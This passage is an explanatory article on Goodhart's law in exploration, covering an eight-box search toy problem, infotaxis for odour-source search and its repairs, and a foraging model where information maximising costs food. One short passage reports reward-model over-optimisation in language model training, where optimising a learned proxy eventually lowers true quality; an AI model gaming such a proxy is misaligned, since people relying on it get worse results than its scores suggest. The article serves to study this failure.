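# When maximising information gain fails to reach the goal: Goodhart's law in exploration objectives

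## Information gain as a stand-in for the goal

Searchers, learning agents and experimenters in statistics, robotics and machine learning often choose the action expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This reduction is called information gain. For a robot searching for a gas leak, information gain measures how much an action improves its estimate of where the leak is. A better estimate usually helps, but the designer wants the robot to reach the leak. Reaching it is the true objective, meaning what the designer wants achieved. Information gain is a proxy, a quantity that the agent optimises in place of the true objective because it is easier to measure or compute. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true objective once someone optimises it. In exploration this can happen even when the agent computes the proxy without error.

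In a toy problem, a prize lies in one of eight boxes, each equally likely. At each step, the searcher either opens a box or asks a yes/no question about the prize's location and gets a true answer. The search ends when the searcher opens the box with the prize, and the aim is to do so in as few steps as possible.

### Belief, entropy and the one-step rule

The searcher's belief is a probability distribution over what it does not know. Here it assigns each box x a probability p(x), which starts at 1/8. Every observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which in this problem amounts to crossing out the boxes that the observation excludes and sharing the probability equally among the rest. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the belief, in bits:

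H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For n equally likely boxes this comes to log₂ n: 3 bits at the start, 2 bits with four boxes left, and 0 when only one remains. Information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. Since the searcher must choose before it observes anything, it averages over the observations o that an action a might bring, which gives the expected information gain:

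G(a) = H(p) − Σ Pr(o | a) H(p after o)

Suppose the searcher asks whether the prize is in the first four boxes. Either answer leaves four possible boxes, so entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. Opening a box instead has a one in eight chance of finding the prize, which reduces entropy to zero. Otherwise seven boxes remain, with an entropy of 2.807 bits. The expected entropy after opening a box is therefore 2.456 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.544 bits.

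No yes/no question can beat an even split. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the general formula in a study of language models that play Battleship by choosing each turn between a question and a shot. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p, and the answerer errs with probability ε, the question's expected gain is

H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

where H_b is the entropy of a two-way outcome. The expression peaks at p = ½. With a perfect answerer the peak is 1 bit, and with one answer in ten wrong it is 0.531.

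*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applies the same measure to a simulated robot's belief about how its body and surroundings respond to its actions, rather than to a belief about a location. The paper also gives an equivalent definition, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the new belief and the old. By this definition, an observation is informative to the extent that it changes the belief.

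Under the one-step rule, an agent computes G(a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest value, without looking further ahead. Infotaxis, a method for tracing an odour to its source, is a well-known example.

In the eight-box problem the rule starts well. Halving yields 1 bit against 0.544 for opening, so the searcher halves. With four boxes left it halves again, 1 bit against 0.811. With two left, asking and opening tie at 1 bit each. Say the searcher asks. It now knows where the prize is, its entropy is zero, and opening the right box would yield 0 bits, exactly as much as opening a wrong one or repeating an old question. The one-step rule gives no reason to take the only action that reaches the goal. (Breaking the tie the other way helps only half the time: if the opened box is empty, the searcher again knows where the prize is and has no reason to fetch it.)

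Practitioners usually decide by hand when to stop gathering information. *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2013) points out that infomax, a rule for visual search that minimises expected future entropy, gives no principled way to decide when to stop looking and respond. Users have to add a threshold so that the search stops once some location is probable enough. The right threshold depends on the goal and can't be derived from entropy.

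### What a bit is worth

The true objective has its own mathematics. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, write it out for a searcher on a grid. The best policy minimises the expected number of steps T to the target, and the fewest expected steps remaining from a belief state s satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursion that defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

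v*(s) = min over a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) [1 + v*(s′)]

with v* = 0 once the searcher has reached the target. Each action costs one step, plus whatever remains afterwards on average.

Eight boxes are few enough to solve by working backwards. With one box left the searcher opens it: 1 step. With two left, opening one takes 1 step half the time and 2 steps otherwise, so 1.5 on average, whereas asking first always takes 2. With four left, halving leads to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 steps, and opening the boxes one after another also averages 2.5. With eight left, halving leads to 3.5 and no first move does better. The best plan is therefore to halve twice and then open boxes, for 3.5 steps on average. (Halving once and then opening has the same average but a worse worst case, five steps instead of four.)

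| Boxes left | Bits from halving | Bits from opening | Average steps left if the searcher asks next | Average steps left if it opens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.544 | 3.5 | 3.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.811 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Both step columns assume best play after the next move. The action that gains more bits is the better one only at eight boxes. At four boxes, asking gains more bits, though the two actions are equally good. At two boxes and at one, both actions gain the same number of bits, though opening is clearly better.

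The searcher should care about the value of information, which is how much an observation can be expected to improve the result on the true objective. In decision analysis, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the phrase refers to the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing, and risk-neutral analysts typically express it in money. In the box problem it is measured in steps. With eight boxes left, a searcher who opens them in turn needs 4.5 steps on average, and one who first gets a halving answer for free needs 2.5, so the answer saves 2 steps. With four boxes left it saves 1 step, and with two left it saves half a step. Each of these answers carries exactly 1 bit, and each takes one step to obtain. After subtracting that step, the searcher gains one step with eight boxes left, gains nothing with four, and loses half a step with two.

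Information can also be useless for reaching the goal. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be red or blue, and the searcher's belief covers colour as well as location. The initial entropy is now 4 bits, and asking "Is it red?" yields 1 bit, as much as the best question about location, but the answer doesn't affect which box to open. *Olfactory search* (2024), a review of search methods, reports the term "benign entropy" for uncertainty between states that call for the same action. It also describes a remedy, which is to compute the entropy of the best action rather than of the state. The question about colour would then yield no gain, but the searcher would still have no incentive to open the last box, because once it knows the best action, the entropy of that action is also zero.

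Information gain is easy to confuse with value because the literature sometimes defines one as the other. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier paper on questions in Battleship, defines the value of a question as its expected information gain. Lindley had a narrower purpose when he introduced the measure to statistics in 1956. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* offers it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". For those experiments, information gain is arguably the goal itself rather than a proxy. The measure also leaves out costs. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, describes the usual practice as choosing the experiment that maximises some measure of information while "setting aside experimental costs". Those costs matter in a search where every question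 uses up a step.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," the wording OpenAI uses in a post on the law's mathematics. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and later writers generalised it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted its effects into four types. People have to take some care to judge whether an answer is helpful or accurate, so OpenAI uses a proxy: it trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then optimises the prediction. As optimisation continues, the true objective improves for a while and then declines. In the settings the post covers, such as summarisation, the decline typically began after about as much optimisation as picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 sampled answers.

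In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured how the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. Their true score came from a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human raters, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) rightly applies this caveat to any inference about deployed systems.

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains on it help the true objective. A stricter definition, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), requires that more proxy reward actually lower the true reward. The eight-box problem meets both definitions on a very small scale. The searcher asks some number of halving questions, then opens boxes until it finds the prize. This takes 4.5 steps on average with no questions, 3.5 with one or two, and 4 with three. The second bit of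 information therefore doesn't shorten the search, and the third lengthens it. A reward model goes wrong partly because it is an imperfect copy of human judgement, but in the box problem over-optimisation occurs even though the searcher measures information perfectly.

### Why designers use the proxy all the same

The first reason is computation. Working backwards succeeds with eight boxes because the searcher can reach only a handful of distinct beliefs. Loisy and Eloy point out that on a grid, the number of possible beliefs grows as (A × O) to the power of the number of steps, where A is the number of actions and O the number of possible observations. For a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, three possible observations and a limit of 100 steps, the count is 12¹⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The one-step rule on the same grid needs twelve belief updates per step.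 A shortcut seems unlikely in general because planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time), as Grand and colleagues note when they settle for looking one step ahead.

The rule is easy to compute, but that does not explain why it should work. Loisy and Eloy see "no reason why greedily reducing uncertainty should minimize the time to reach the source" unless entropy and search time were linearly related, which they are not. They call the rule's supposedly good performance "somewhat surprising", then spend much of the paper showing that it does perform well in odour search.

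Task rewards are also often too sparse to learn from. In one control problem that Houthooft and colleagues used, a car in a valley receives a reward of +1 when it escapes up the right-hand side and nothing before that. Until the car first gets out, the learning algorithm has no signal about which behaviour is better. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal in this task or in two similar ones. Information gain supplies a signal at every step, so Houthooft and colleagues added it to the task reward, with a weight that sets how strongly the agent explores. They had to approximate the information gain because computing the exact updated belief is generally intractable for models of this kind.

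Knowledge also carries over between tasks. A model of how a pendulum swings is useful whatever one later wants the pendulum to do. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mountain car, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The agents explored without a task, then used the learned model to solve one. Methods that reached an accurate model sooner generally also reached good task performance sooner. Agents that planned whole trajectories for information did better than agents that collected an information bonus one step at a time. Schultheis and colleagues attribute the popularity of one-step bonuses to their easy implementation, wide applicability and good results in games, and their weakness in control problems to their neglect of long-term effects.

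People also seem to benefit from information. When human pairs played Battleship for Grand and colleagues, those who asked more questions aimed better, with a correlation of 0.684. The sample was small, at 42 participants, and keener players may both ask more and shoot better, but the result fits the expectation that asking helps.

### When a failure counts against the proxy

An information-seeking agent can do badly for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law. To attribute its failure to the proxy, one has to show that the agent achieved high information gain and still missed the goal.

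Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, show that an agent that greedily minimises expected entropy can get stuck for a time in a wrongly biased belief, because the observations that would overturn the belief would first raise its entropy. This failure does not qualify here, since the agent has failed to learn and their repair is a better criterion for learning. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, prove that in their model the information-maximising strategy ends up with the best possible long-run information about where the food comes from but still does not maximise the forager's expected utility, so poor learning cannot explain the shortfall.

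Results from real experiments are often harder to interpret. Grand and colleagues had language models draw up several candidate questions and ask the one with the highest expected information gain. The gain per question rose by up to 0.227 bits, to 94% of the theoretical ceiling, and the share of uninformative questions asked by Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models tested, fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. But targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. Although this looks like Goodhart's law, Grand and colleagues suggest instead that weaker models cannot turn answers into good shots, and their results support that explanation. When they also computed the shots from the updated belief and added a rule for when to ask and when to shoot, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.764, from 0.367 for the unaided model.

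Failures caused by short-sighted planning also need to be separated from failures caused by using information as the target. If an agent does badly under the one-step rule but well when it plans further ahead for information, the planning was at fault and information was a serviceable target. Longer planning would not fix the eight-box searcher, because its target is at fault. Even if it planned a hundred steps ahead, it could collect at most 3 bits, and it can get all of them without opening the box that holds the prize.

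## Searching for the source of an odour

Infotaxis applies the one-step rule to finding the source of a smell in moving air or water. The true objective is to reach the source in as few steps as possible.

A bacterium can find food by chemotaxis, moving towards higher concentrations of a nutrient. This works over short distances, where the concentration rises smoothly. Over longer distances, turbulence breaks an odour into scattered patches, so a moth or a robot smells only occasional brief whiffs. Far from the source, it would have to stand still for an extremely long time to detect a gradient by averaging the signal. Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007) proposed infotaxis for these conditions in *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*.

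### From detections to a belief

The searcher moves on a grid and at each step registers some number of detections, or "hits", usually none. In the model, the source emits particles at a steady rate, turbulence spreads them, and each particle disappears after a while. The average number of hits per step therefore falls with the distance d from the source. In three dimensions and without wind, Loisy and Eloy write it as

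μ(d) = RΔt · (a/d) · e^(−d/λ)

where R is the emission rate, Δt the length of a step, a the searcher's radius and λ roughly how far a particle travels before it disappears. The actual number of hits varies randomly around this average (it follows a Poisson distribution). Take RΔt = 2, a λ of five cells and a searcher one cell wide. One cell from the source, it registers something in 56% of steps. Five cells away the figure is 7%, and ten cells away 1.3%.

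After each step the searcher updates its belief by Bayes' rule, weighting every cell by the chance that a source there would have produced the hits it just registered. The probability of a cell it has visited without finding the source drops to zero. With the numbers above, a hit multiplies the probability of a location five cells away, relative to one ten cells away, by about five. A step without a hit lowers that ratio by only 6%, but twenty such steps at those distances reduce it to about 30% of its starting value.

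### Choosing the move

The searcher then computes the expected information gain of each possible move. For a neighbouring cell r this is

G(r) = P(r) · H + (1 − P(r)) · Σ ρₖ(r) [H − Hₖ(r)]

P(r) is the probability that the source is in r, H is the current entropy, ρₖ(r) is the probability of registering k hits in r, and Hₖ(r) is the entropy that would remain after k hits there without finding the source. The first term accounts for finding the source, which removes all the uncertainty. The second accounts for what the searcher would learn if the source isn't there. Vergassola and colleagues call the first term exploitative, because it favours cells where the source is likely to be, and the second exploratory. The sum combines both tendencies without a tunable weight.

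They expected this rule to lead to the source because hits arrive more often near it, so information accumulates faster there. A searcher that follows the highest rate of information should therefore approach the source much as a bacterium climbs a concentration gradient. They also derived a lower bound on the average search time, e^(S−1), where S is the entropy calculated using natural logarithms; if the bound holds, a search cannot be quick on average while entropy is high.

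In their simulations, on a grid of 512 by 512 cells with particles that typically travelled about 50 cells, the average search time grew only linearly with the starting distance once that distance was large. Without wind, the searcher spiralled outwards from its starting point until hits gave it a direction. With wind, it moved upwind in zigzags and wide crosswind sweeps. Moths follow similar paths, though the researchers caution that this doesn't imply similar mechanisms. They also ran the method on recorded dye concentrations from a turbulent jet. Hits in the recordings came in clusters, and the search took twice as long as in a model with independent hits.

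The first term of G(r), however, counts reaching the source only as an observation that removes the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the source is in the cell to the east with probability 0.9 and in the cell to the west with probability 0.1. A step in either direction reveals where the source is, so both gain 0.469 bits and infotaxis ranks them equally, even though reaching the source takes 1.2 steps on average when going east first and 2.8 when going west first.

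### Counting steps to the source

To measure how much this hinders the search, Loisy and Eloy ran infotaxis on grids of one to four dimensions and scored it on reaching the source. The searcher must move to an adjacent cell at each step, and has a perfect memory and a correct model of how hits arise. It starts just after a first hit, on a grid large enough that the edges hardly matter. There is no wind, so a hit gives no clue about direction, which makes the problem as hard as possible. Two numbers describe each setting, the problem size (λ measured in cells) and the source intensity (RΔt). They typically ran at least 6,400 searches per setting in two dimensions and more in one and three, but only 1,000 to 4,000 in four dimensions, where simulation takes a lot of computation.

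A search that never ends would make the average number of steps infinite, so they reported two scores: the probability of never finding the source, and the average number of steps in successful searches. Infotaxis had a failure probability below 0.001 in almost all settings. It also took fewer steps on average than an exhaustive sweep of the grid, except on small one-dimensional problems with weak sources. Very long searches were rare, but somewhat more common than the exponential decay reported in 2007 implied.

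The exceptions on reliability were small problems with strong sources, where hits carry so much information that the searcher can work out the source's exact location from a distance. The entropy of the searcher's belief is then zero, no move can reduce it further, and Loisy and Eloy call the searcher "lost". This is the eight-box failure in a more realistic search. A stronger signal makes infotaxis less reliable here, even though it should make the search easier. Loisy and Eloy regard the problem as marginal and say that one could easily fix it by sending the searcher to the source once it knows the location for certain. That seems right in that case, but the rule would not help the searcher choose between east and west in the example above, where it is only 90% sure.

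A larger loss occurs in one dimension. Suppose the searcher stands in the middle of a line and the source is too weak to smell. On each side, the source is one cell away with probability 0.4, two cells away with probability 0.08 and three with probability 0.02. The searcher steps right and finds nothing. Stepping back would yield no information because it has already searched that cell, so infotaxis carries on to the right-hand end. Even if it then walks straight back to search the left side, the search takes 4.24 steps on average. A searcher that turns round after the first cell and searches the whole left side next takes 3.04. Similarly, in Loisy and Eloy's simulations, infotaxis without hits went to one end of the line and then to the other, while better policies went back and forth, a little further each time.

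### What counts as success

Whether researchers notice such failures depends on how they score a search. In *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment*, Duque Rodríguez, Gómez-Ullate and Mejía-Monasterio (2014) ended each search when entropy fell below 0.0001, whether or not the searcher had reached the source. They chose this rule so that a robot could decide by itself when to stop and could report a source from a distance.

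In one set of runs with strong sources, they simplified the calculation by ignoring the possibility of more than 20 hits in a step. The searcher's belief peaked exactly at the source, but the searcher itself got stuck at about the distance where it should expect 20 hits. They counted these searches as successful and took them as a sign of the method's robustness, whereas Loisy and Eloy's score would count them all as failures. Either verdict can be right, depending on whether the user wants to know where the source is or needs a robot to reach it. However, the runs are weak evidence against the proxy itself, because the simplification made the searcher compute its information gain wrongly.

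Duque Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the searcher a false model of its surroundings. When it assumed that the source emitted far less than it really did, entropy could fall below the threshold while the searcher's belief peaked in the wrong place. When it assumed that the source emitted far more, the search tended to run out of time. Infotaxis worked only if the assumed emission rate was between about 0.5 and 2.5 times the true one. Entropy measures how confident the searcher is, and a searcher with a bad model can be confident and wrong. These failures come from the model, so they don't show that accurate information is a poor target.

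### Planning further ahead for information

Infotaxis looks only one step ahead, which might explain some of its losses, as Barbieri, Cocco and Monasson (2010) suspected in *On the trajectories and performance of Infotaxis, an information-based greedy search algorithm*. They let the searcher move through continuous space instead of on a grid, and found that it lingered around the site of each hit before moving on. On a grid, the probability that the source is in a given cell drops to zero once the searcher visits it, which pushes the searcher elsewhere. A path through continuous space covers no area, so this effect is too weak to stop the searcher from lingering.

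In simulations by Barbieri and colleagues, the searcher almost always succeeded in two dimensions but only about 80% of the time in three, with roughly 200 runs behind each estimate. Even the 80% may be too high, because they counted a search as successful once the searcher came within the distance at which hits can arrive so fast that it stops altogether. The near-perfect reliability that Loisy and Eloy report in three dimensions may therefore be partly due to the grid. Barbieri and colleagues attributed the lingering to the greedy rule and suggested a longer planning horizon, which they left for future work.

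Loisy and Eloy tested longer horizons with N-step infotaxis, which considers every sequence of N moves, with all the hits that might follow, and maximises the total information gained by the end. The computation needed grows exponentially with N, so the method is of little practical use, but it helps to distinguish the effect of planning too few moves ahead from the effect of maximising the wrong quantity. In one dimension, the average search time fell by 40% in the smallest problem (λ of one cell), by 15% with a λ of five cells and by 7% with a λ of ten, where longer planning might have helped further. In two dimensions, it fell by 3% in the smallest problem and 11% in a larger one. In three dimensions, the improvement levelled off at 3% in the only size they tried.

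Short-sightedness therefore accounts for part of the loss, but not all of it, because planning further ahead did not always help. As N increased, the search time first fell and then either levelled off or rose again, a pattern similar to that of over-optimised reward models. In the smallest two-dimensional problem, planning five steps ahead was worse than planning one. Loisy and Eloy take this as further evidence that entropy and remaining search time are not proportional. Planning five steps ahead may do worse because the total gain doesn't depend on when the information arrives, so a plan that would find the source on the fifth step scores as well as one that would find it on the second. The one-step rule favours early information to some extent, since it counts only what the next move brings.

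### Adding distance to the objective

The repair that Loisy and Eloy propose, space-aware infotaxis, keeps the one-step horizon and changes the quantity that the searcher minimises. Entropy depends only on the probabilities and takes no account of where the searcher is. They therefore combine it with D, the average distance to the source under the current belief, counted in grid moves:

J = log₂(D + 2^(H−1) − ½)

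with J = 0 once the searcher has arrived. At each step the searcher picks the move with the lowest expected J.

The expression inside the brackets is a rough estimate of the number of steps left. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely cells. If the searcher could jump freely between cells, and the first one cost nothing, checking N of them in turn would take (N − 1)/2 steps on average. Substituting 2^H for N gives 2^(H−1) − ½. If the searcher knew where the source was, it would need D steps. Loisy and Eloy simply assume that the two costs add. They take the logarithm to give J a mathematical property of the true value function (concavity, explained below), and because the formula then reduces to infotaxis when D is set to zero. (Strictly, that also requires dropping the ½.)

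The new objective removes the zero-entropy failure. If the source is known to be four cells away, J is log₂ 4 = 2, and a step towards it lowers J to log₂ 3 = 1.58. The objective also favours going east over going west. Going east leaves an expected J of 0.1, because there is a 10% chance that the source turns out to be two cells behind, while going west leaves 0.9.

To find out how close this comes to the best possible search, Loisy and Eloy trained neural networks to approximate v*, the fewest expected steps remaining from any belief. Training adjusted each network until its estimates came as close as possible to satisfying the Bellman equation. They kept enlarging the networks until the resulting searches stopped improving, which suggests but doesn't prove that the policies are close to optimal. Training was expensive, so they did this only in one and two dimensions. (In a later benchmark,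 Loisy and Heinonen (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, found this kind of learning competitive with standard solvers for the same problem.)

| Change in average search time, compared with infotaxis | 1D | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning several steps ahead for information | 7 to 40% shorter | 3 to 11% shorter; longer in one setting | about 3% shorter |
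| Space-aware infotaxis | 10 to 50% shorter | 5 to 15% shorter | 2 to 3% shorter |
| Policy learned by reinforcement learning | 20 to 50% shorter | 5 to 15% shorter | not trained |

In the cases where Loisy and Eloy could compare them, space-aware infotaxis came very close to the learned policies, even though it has no adjustable parameter and takes about as much computation as infotaxis. The searcher has the same belief and the same one-step horizon as in infotaxis, so the improvement must come from the change of objective.

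In two and three dimensions, the repair works only if the source is strong enough to give some hits. With a very weak source, the searcher spirals outwards for a while, then returns to the centre and stays there. Distance is probably the cause. After a spiral with no hits, the remaining probability forms a ring around the searched area, and the point with the lowest average distance to a ring is its centre, where the source certainly isn't. For such cases, Loisy and Eloy recommend a plain exhaustive spiral, which is roughly what infotaxis does when it detects no odour.

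### Why reducing uncertainty usually works

The obvious alternative to gathering information is to head for where the source probably is. Loisy and Eloy tried four such policies: going to the cell most likely to contain the source, choosing the next move by a vote over all possible locations, minimising the expected distance after the next step, and maximising the chance of finding the source on the next step. All four were far less reliable than infotaxis, with failure rates typically above 1% or even 10%. The policy that maximised the immediate chance of success went astray when hits were few. The others tended to get caught in loops because, without wind, the belief is highly symmetrical and the searcher keeps moving back and forth between equally good candidates. *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence* (2025) also warns that greedy search ignores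 how misleading a detection can be. Given these failure rates, an extra 5 to 15% of search time seems a modest sacrifice for reliability.

Loisy and Eloy reject the explanation for this success that Vergassola and colleagues gave in 2007. The lower bound on search time assumes that the searcher's belief changes only by ruling out visited cells, so it holds only when there are no cues along the way. In the box problem with 64 boxes instead of eight, the bound is 23.5 steps, but a searcher that asks halving questions needs only 6.5 on average. Loisy and Eloy also point out that if the bound were the reason for minimising entropy, the searcher should minimise the expected value of an exponential of the entropy instead. They tried this, and it did worse than infotaxis.

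Their own explanation relies on v* being concave, which means that v* at a mixture of two beliefs is at least as high as the average of v* at the two beliefs. To see why, suppose a searcher learns which of two beliefs is correct. On average it can't need more steps than it did before, because it could always ignore the answer and follow its old plan. So v* tends to be high in the middle of the space of beliefs, where many locations are possible, and low in the corners, where the searcher is certain. Entropy is also concave, and it reaches zero in the same corners. Loisy and Eloy trace the argument to early work on robot navigation, which proposed minimising entropy for this reason.

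The argument shows only that v* and entropy have similar shapes. Suppose the source is either one cell to the east or three cells to the west, with probability q of being in the west, and there is no odour to guide the search. Going east first takes 1 + 4q steps on average and going west first takes 7 − 4q, so v* is the smaller of the two. It rises from 1 step at q = 0 to a peak of 4 at q = 0.75, then falls to 3 at q = 1. Entropy peaks at q = 0.5 and is zero at both ends. Because both curves rise and then fall, learning more tends to lower both. But entropy is zero whenever the source's location is known, whether it is one cell away or three, and as q goes from 0.5 to 0.75, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81 while the expected search lengthens from 3 steps to 4.

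Concavity may also explain why infotaxis is harder to beat in higher dimensions. The number of cells where the source might be grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the searcher spends a larger share of its time telling locations apart, and during that phase reducing entropy is close to the right thing to do. Loisy and Eloy acknowledge that good policies may instead be harder to find in higher dimensions. The evidence can't yet rule this out, because they had no near-optimal policy in three dimensions and compared infotaxis only with longer planning and their own formula.

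### Searches in realistic turbulence

These results come from a simple model of how odours spread. In *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2024) instead used detection probabilities from a detailed simulation of turbulence, at four wind speeds and in still conditions. They computed near-optimal policies with SARSOP, an algorithm that approximately solves the Bellman equation, and compared the resulting paths with those of infotaxis. At any moment, at least about half of the searchers still looking for the source had detected nothing since the start, so how a searcher behaves when it smells nothing matters a great deal.

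In a strong wind, the near-optimal searcher zigzags upwind through the narrow cone in which the source probably lies. If it still has no hit after a long time, it goes back downwind to near its starting point. It does this because the probability of finding the source decreases with distance upwind, until the next strip is no more promising than the areas just outside the cone near the start, which it skipped earlier. Infotaxis produces the same zigzag but almost never makes the return. The cause may be the same as on the line: the way back crosses ground the searcher has already covered, and the one-step rule does not count what lies beyond.

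That comparison still treated successive detections as independent. In a real flow they are not, because a searcher that has just entered a patch of odour is likely to smell it again a moment later. The same team, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, ran the searches on the simulated concentrations themselves, with these correlations left in. They also turned space-aware infotaxis into a family of policies with a parameter λ (unrelated to the distance λ above), which minimise

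J_λ = log[(1 − λ)e^H + λD]

Here λ = 0 gives infotaxis and λ = 1 gives a searcher guided only by distance. For each condition, they reported the best value of λ they found.

With wind, the near-optimal policies generally still beat the best member of the space-aware family, even though they had been computed for independent detections. Without wind, the space-aware family won at all five correlation strengths that Heinonen and colleagues tested, and at three of them its best member was pure infotaxis. Loisy and Eloy's finding that adding distance brings a searcher close to the optimum in still conditions holds for independent detections, but Heinonen and colleagues conclude that it isn't generally true for correlated ones.

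Their explanation is that the searcher becomes overconfident because it counts several hits from one patch as separate pieces of evidence. This hurts a policy that heads for the likely source more than one that keeps checking. Preferring information therefore partly protects the searcher when its model is wrong, although it wastes steps when the model is right. Including the correlations between hits in the searcher's model improved the near-optimal policies, typically by 5 to 15%, but not enough to match space-aware infotaxis in still conditions.

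Extra readings can also harm the search in these flows, even when the searcher calculates that each one is expected to reduce its uncertainty. Heinonen and colleagues let the searcher take several readings between moves. When they drew the readings independently, more of them always helped. With readings from the simulated flow, performance was best at about one reading per move and got worse beyond that, mainly because more searches failed. A burst of correlated readings could fix the searcher's belief on the wrong place early on and lead it into a region with almost nothing to smell.

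The best balance between information and distance thus depends on the flow, and tuning it for each condition gives up the main convenience of Loisy and Eloy's formula. *Olfactory pursuit* (2026), which extends infotaxis to a moving source, also tunes such a weight separately for each setting.

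## Pursuing a target that moves

Loisy and Eloy counted the steps a searcher took to reach a stationary source, so what it learned about the source's location remained true. When the target moves, that knowledge goes out of date at every step, and an animal that lives off a moving food source has to keep finding it. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas analysed this problem in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

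They wanted to test an idea from theoretical biology, where some researchers had argued that evolution should favour efficient information processing because an inefficient animal wastes energy. The strong form of this idea is that any behaviour that is optimal for survival must also be optimal for gaining information, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Why the creature stands beside its food

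In the model, a creature and a food source occupy a ring of N sites. At each step the food moves one site left with probability x, one site right with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. The creature can jump to any site without penalty. When it lands, it eats an amount L_d that shrinks as its distance d from the food grows. It also observes d exactly, but not the direction. It knows x and remembers everything, so its belief is as accurate as its observations allow.

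Suppose the creature has just learned where the food is and must choose its next site before finding out where the food goes next. If it jumps to the food's last site, it will observe a distance of 0 or 1. A distance of 1, which has probability 2x, leaves it with one bit of uncertainty, because the food is equally likely to have gone left or right. If the creature lands one site to the right instead, the distance will be 0 if the food moved right, 1 if it stayed and 2 if it moved left, so the creature always learns where the food is. With x = 0.26, the creature gains 1.52 bits on average by landing beside the food's last site, compared with 1.00 by landing on it.

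An information maximiser that knows where the food is therefore jumps to a site beside it, and does the same at every later step. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas prove that a creature in this world is best informed when it knows the food's current location. Planning one step ahead already gives it that knowledge every time, so planning further ahead would not gain it any more information. Short-sighted planning accounted for part of infotaxis's losses in the search for a fixed source, but it can't account for any loss of food here.

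Information gain alone gives the creature no reason to stay near the food. Every site on the ring is as informative as the one beside the food, except for the food's last site and the site directly opposite. The paper's information maximiser breaks ties in favour of the informative site with the most expected food, and only this rule keeps it close. On a ring of 100 sites with x = 0.26, a creature that broke ties at random would land on the food about 0.5% of the time, while one that ignored its observations and jumped to a random site would do so 1% of the time. The tie-breaking rule therefore makes information seeking look better in the paper's comparison than it would on its own.

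### What each strategy eats

From its place beside the food's last site, the information maximiser ends up on the food with probability x, one site away with probability 1 − 2x, and two sites away with probability x. Its expected food per step is

xL₀ + (1 − 2x)L₁ + xL₂ = L₁ + x(L₀ − 2L₁ + L₂)

The information maximiser starts from L₁, the second-best amount, and gets L₀ only when the food happens to step onto its site. The bracket on the right equals (L₀ − L₁) − (L₁ − L₂), or how much more food the creature loses on the first step away from the source than on the second. This is positive if the supply falls off most steeply close to the source, as in the paper's main example. In that case the information maximiser eats more as the food becomes harder to predict.

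The paper compares the information maximiser with two other strategies. A maximum-likelihood creature always jumps to the site where the food is most likely to be next. A hybrid does this only when it knows where the food is, and otherwise copies the information maximiser. The comparison is simplest for a predator that eats only when it lands on its prey, because its intake then depends only on the share of time it spends on the prey. That share is x for the information maximiser, (2 − 2x)/(4 + x) for maximum likelihood and (1 − x)²/(1 + 2x) for the hybrid.

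| Strategy | Average uncertainty about the food's next site, x = 0.30 | Time on the food, x = 0.26 | Time on the food, x = 0.30 | Time on the food, x = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximiser | 1.57 bits | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 1.83 bits | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.04 bits | 35% | 33% | 31% |

The information maximiser is the best informed of the three at every value of x that the paper considers, and the maximum-likelihood creature is the worst informed. At x = 0.30, however, their order for time spent on the food is exactly the reverse, with the maximum-likelihood creature there most often. At x = 0.26 the information maximiser is on the food 28% less often than the hybrid, and it is on the food most often only once x exceeds about 0.317. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2012), in *Pursuit of Food versus Pursuit of Information in Markov Chain Models*, the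 journal version of the study, describe this shortfall as an "ineliminable structural cost" of collecting as much information as possible.

### Why information wins when the food is least predictable

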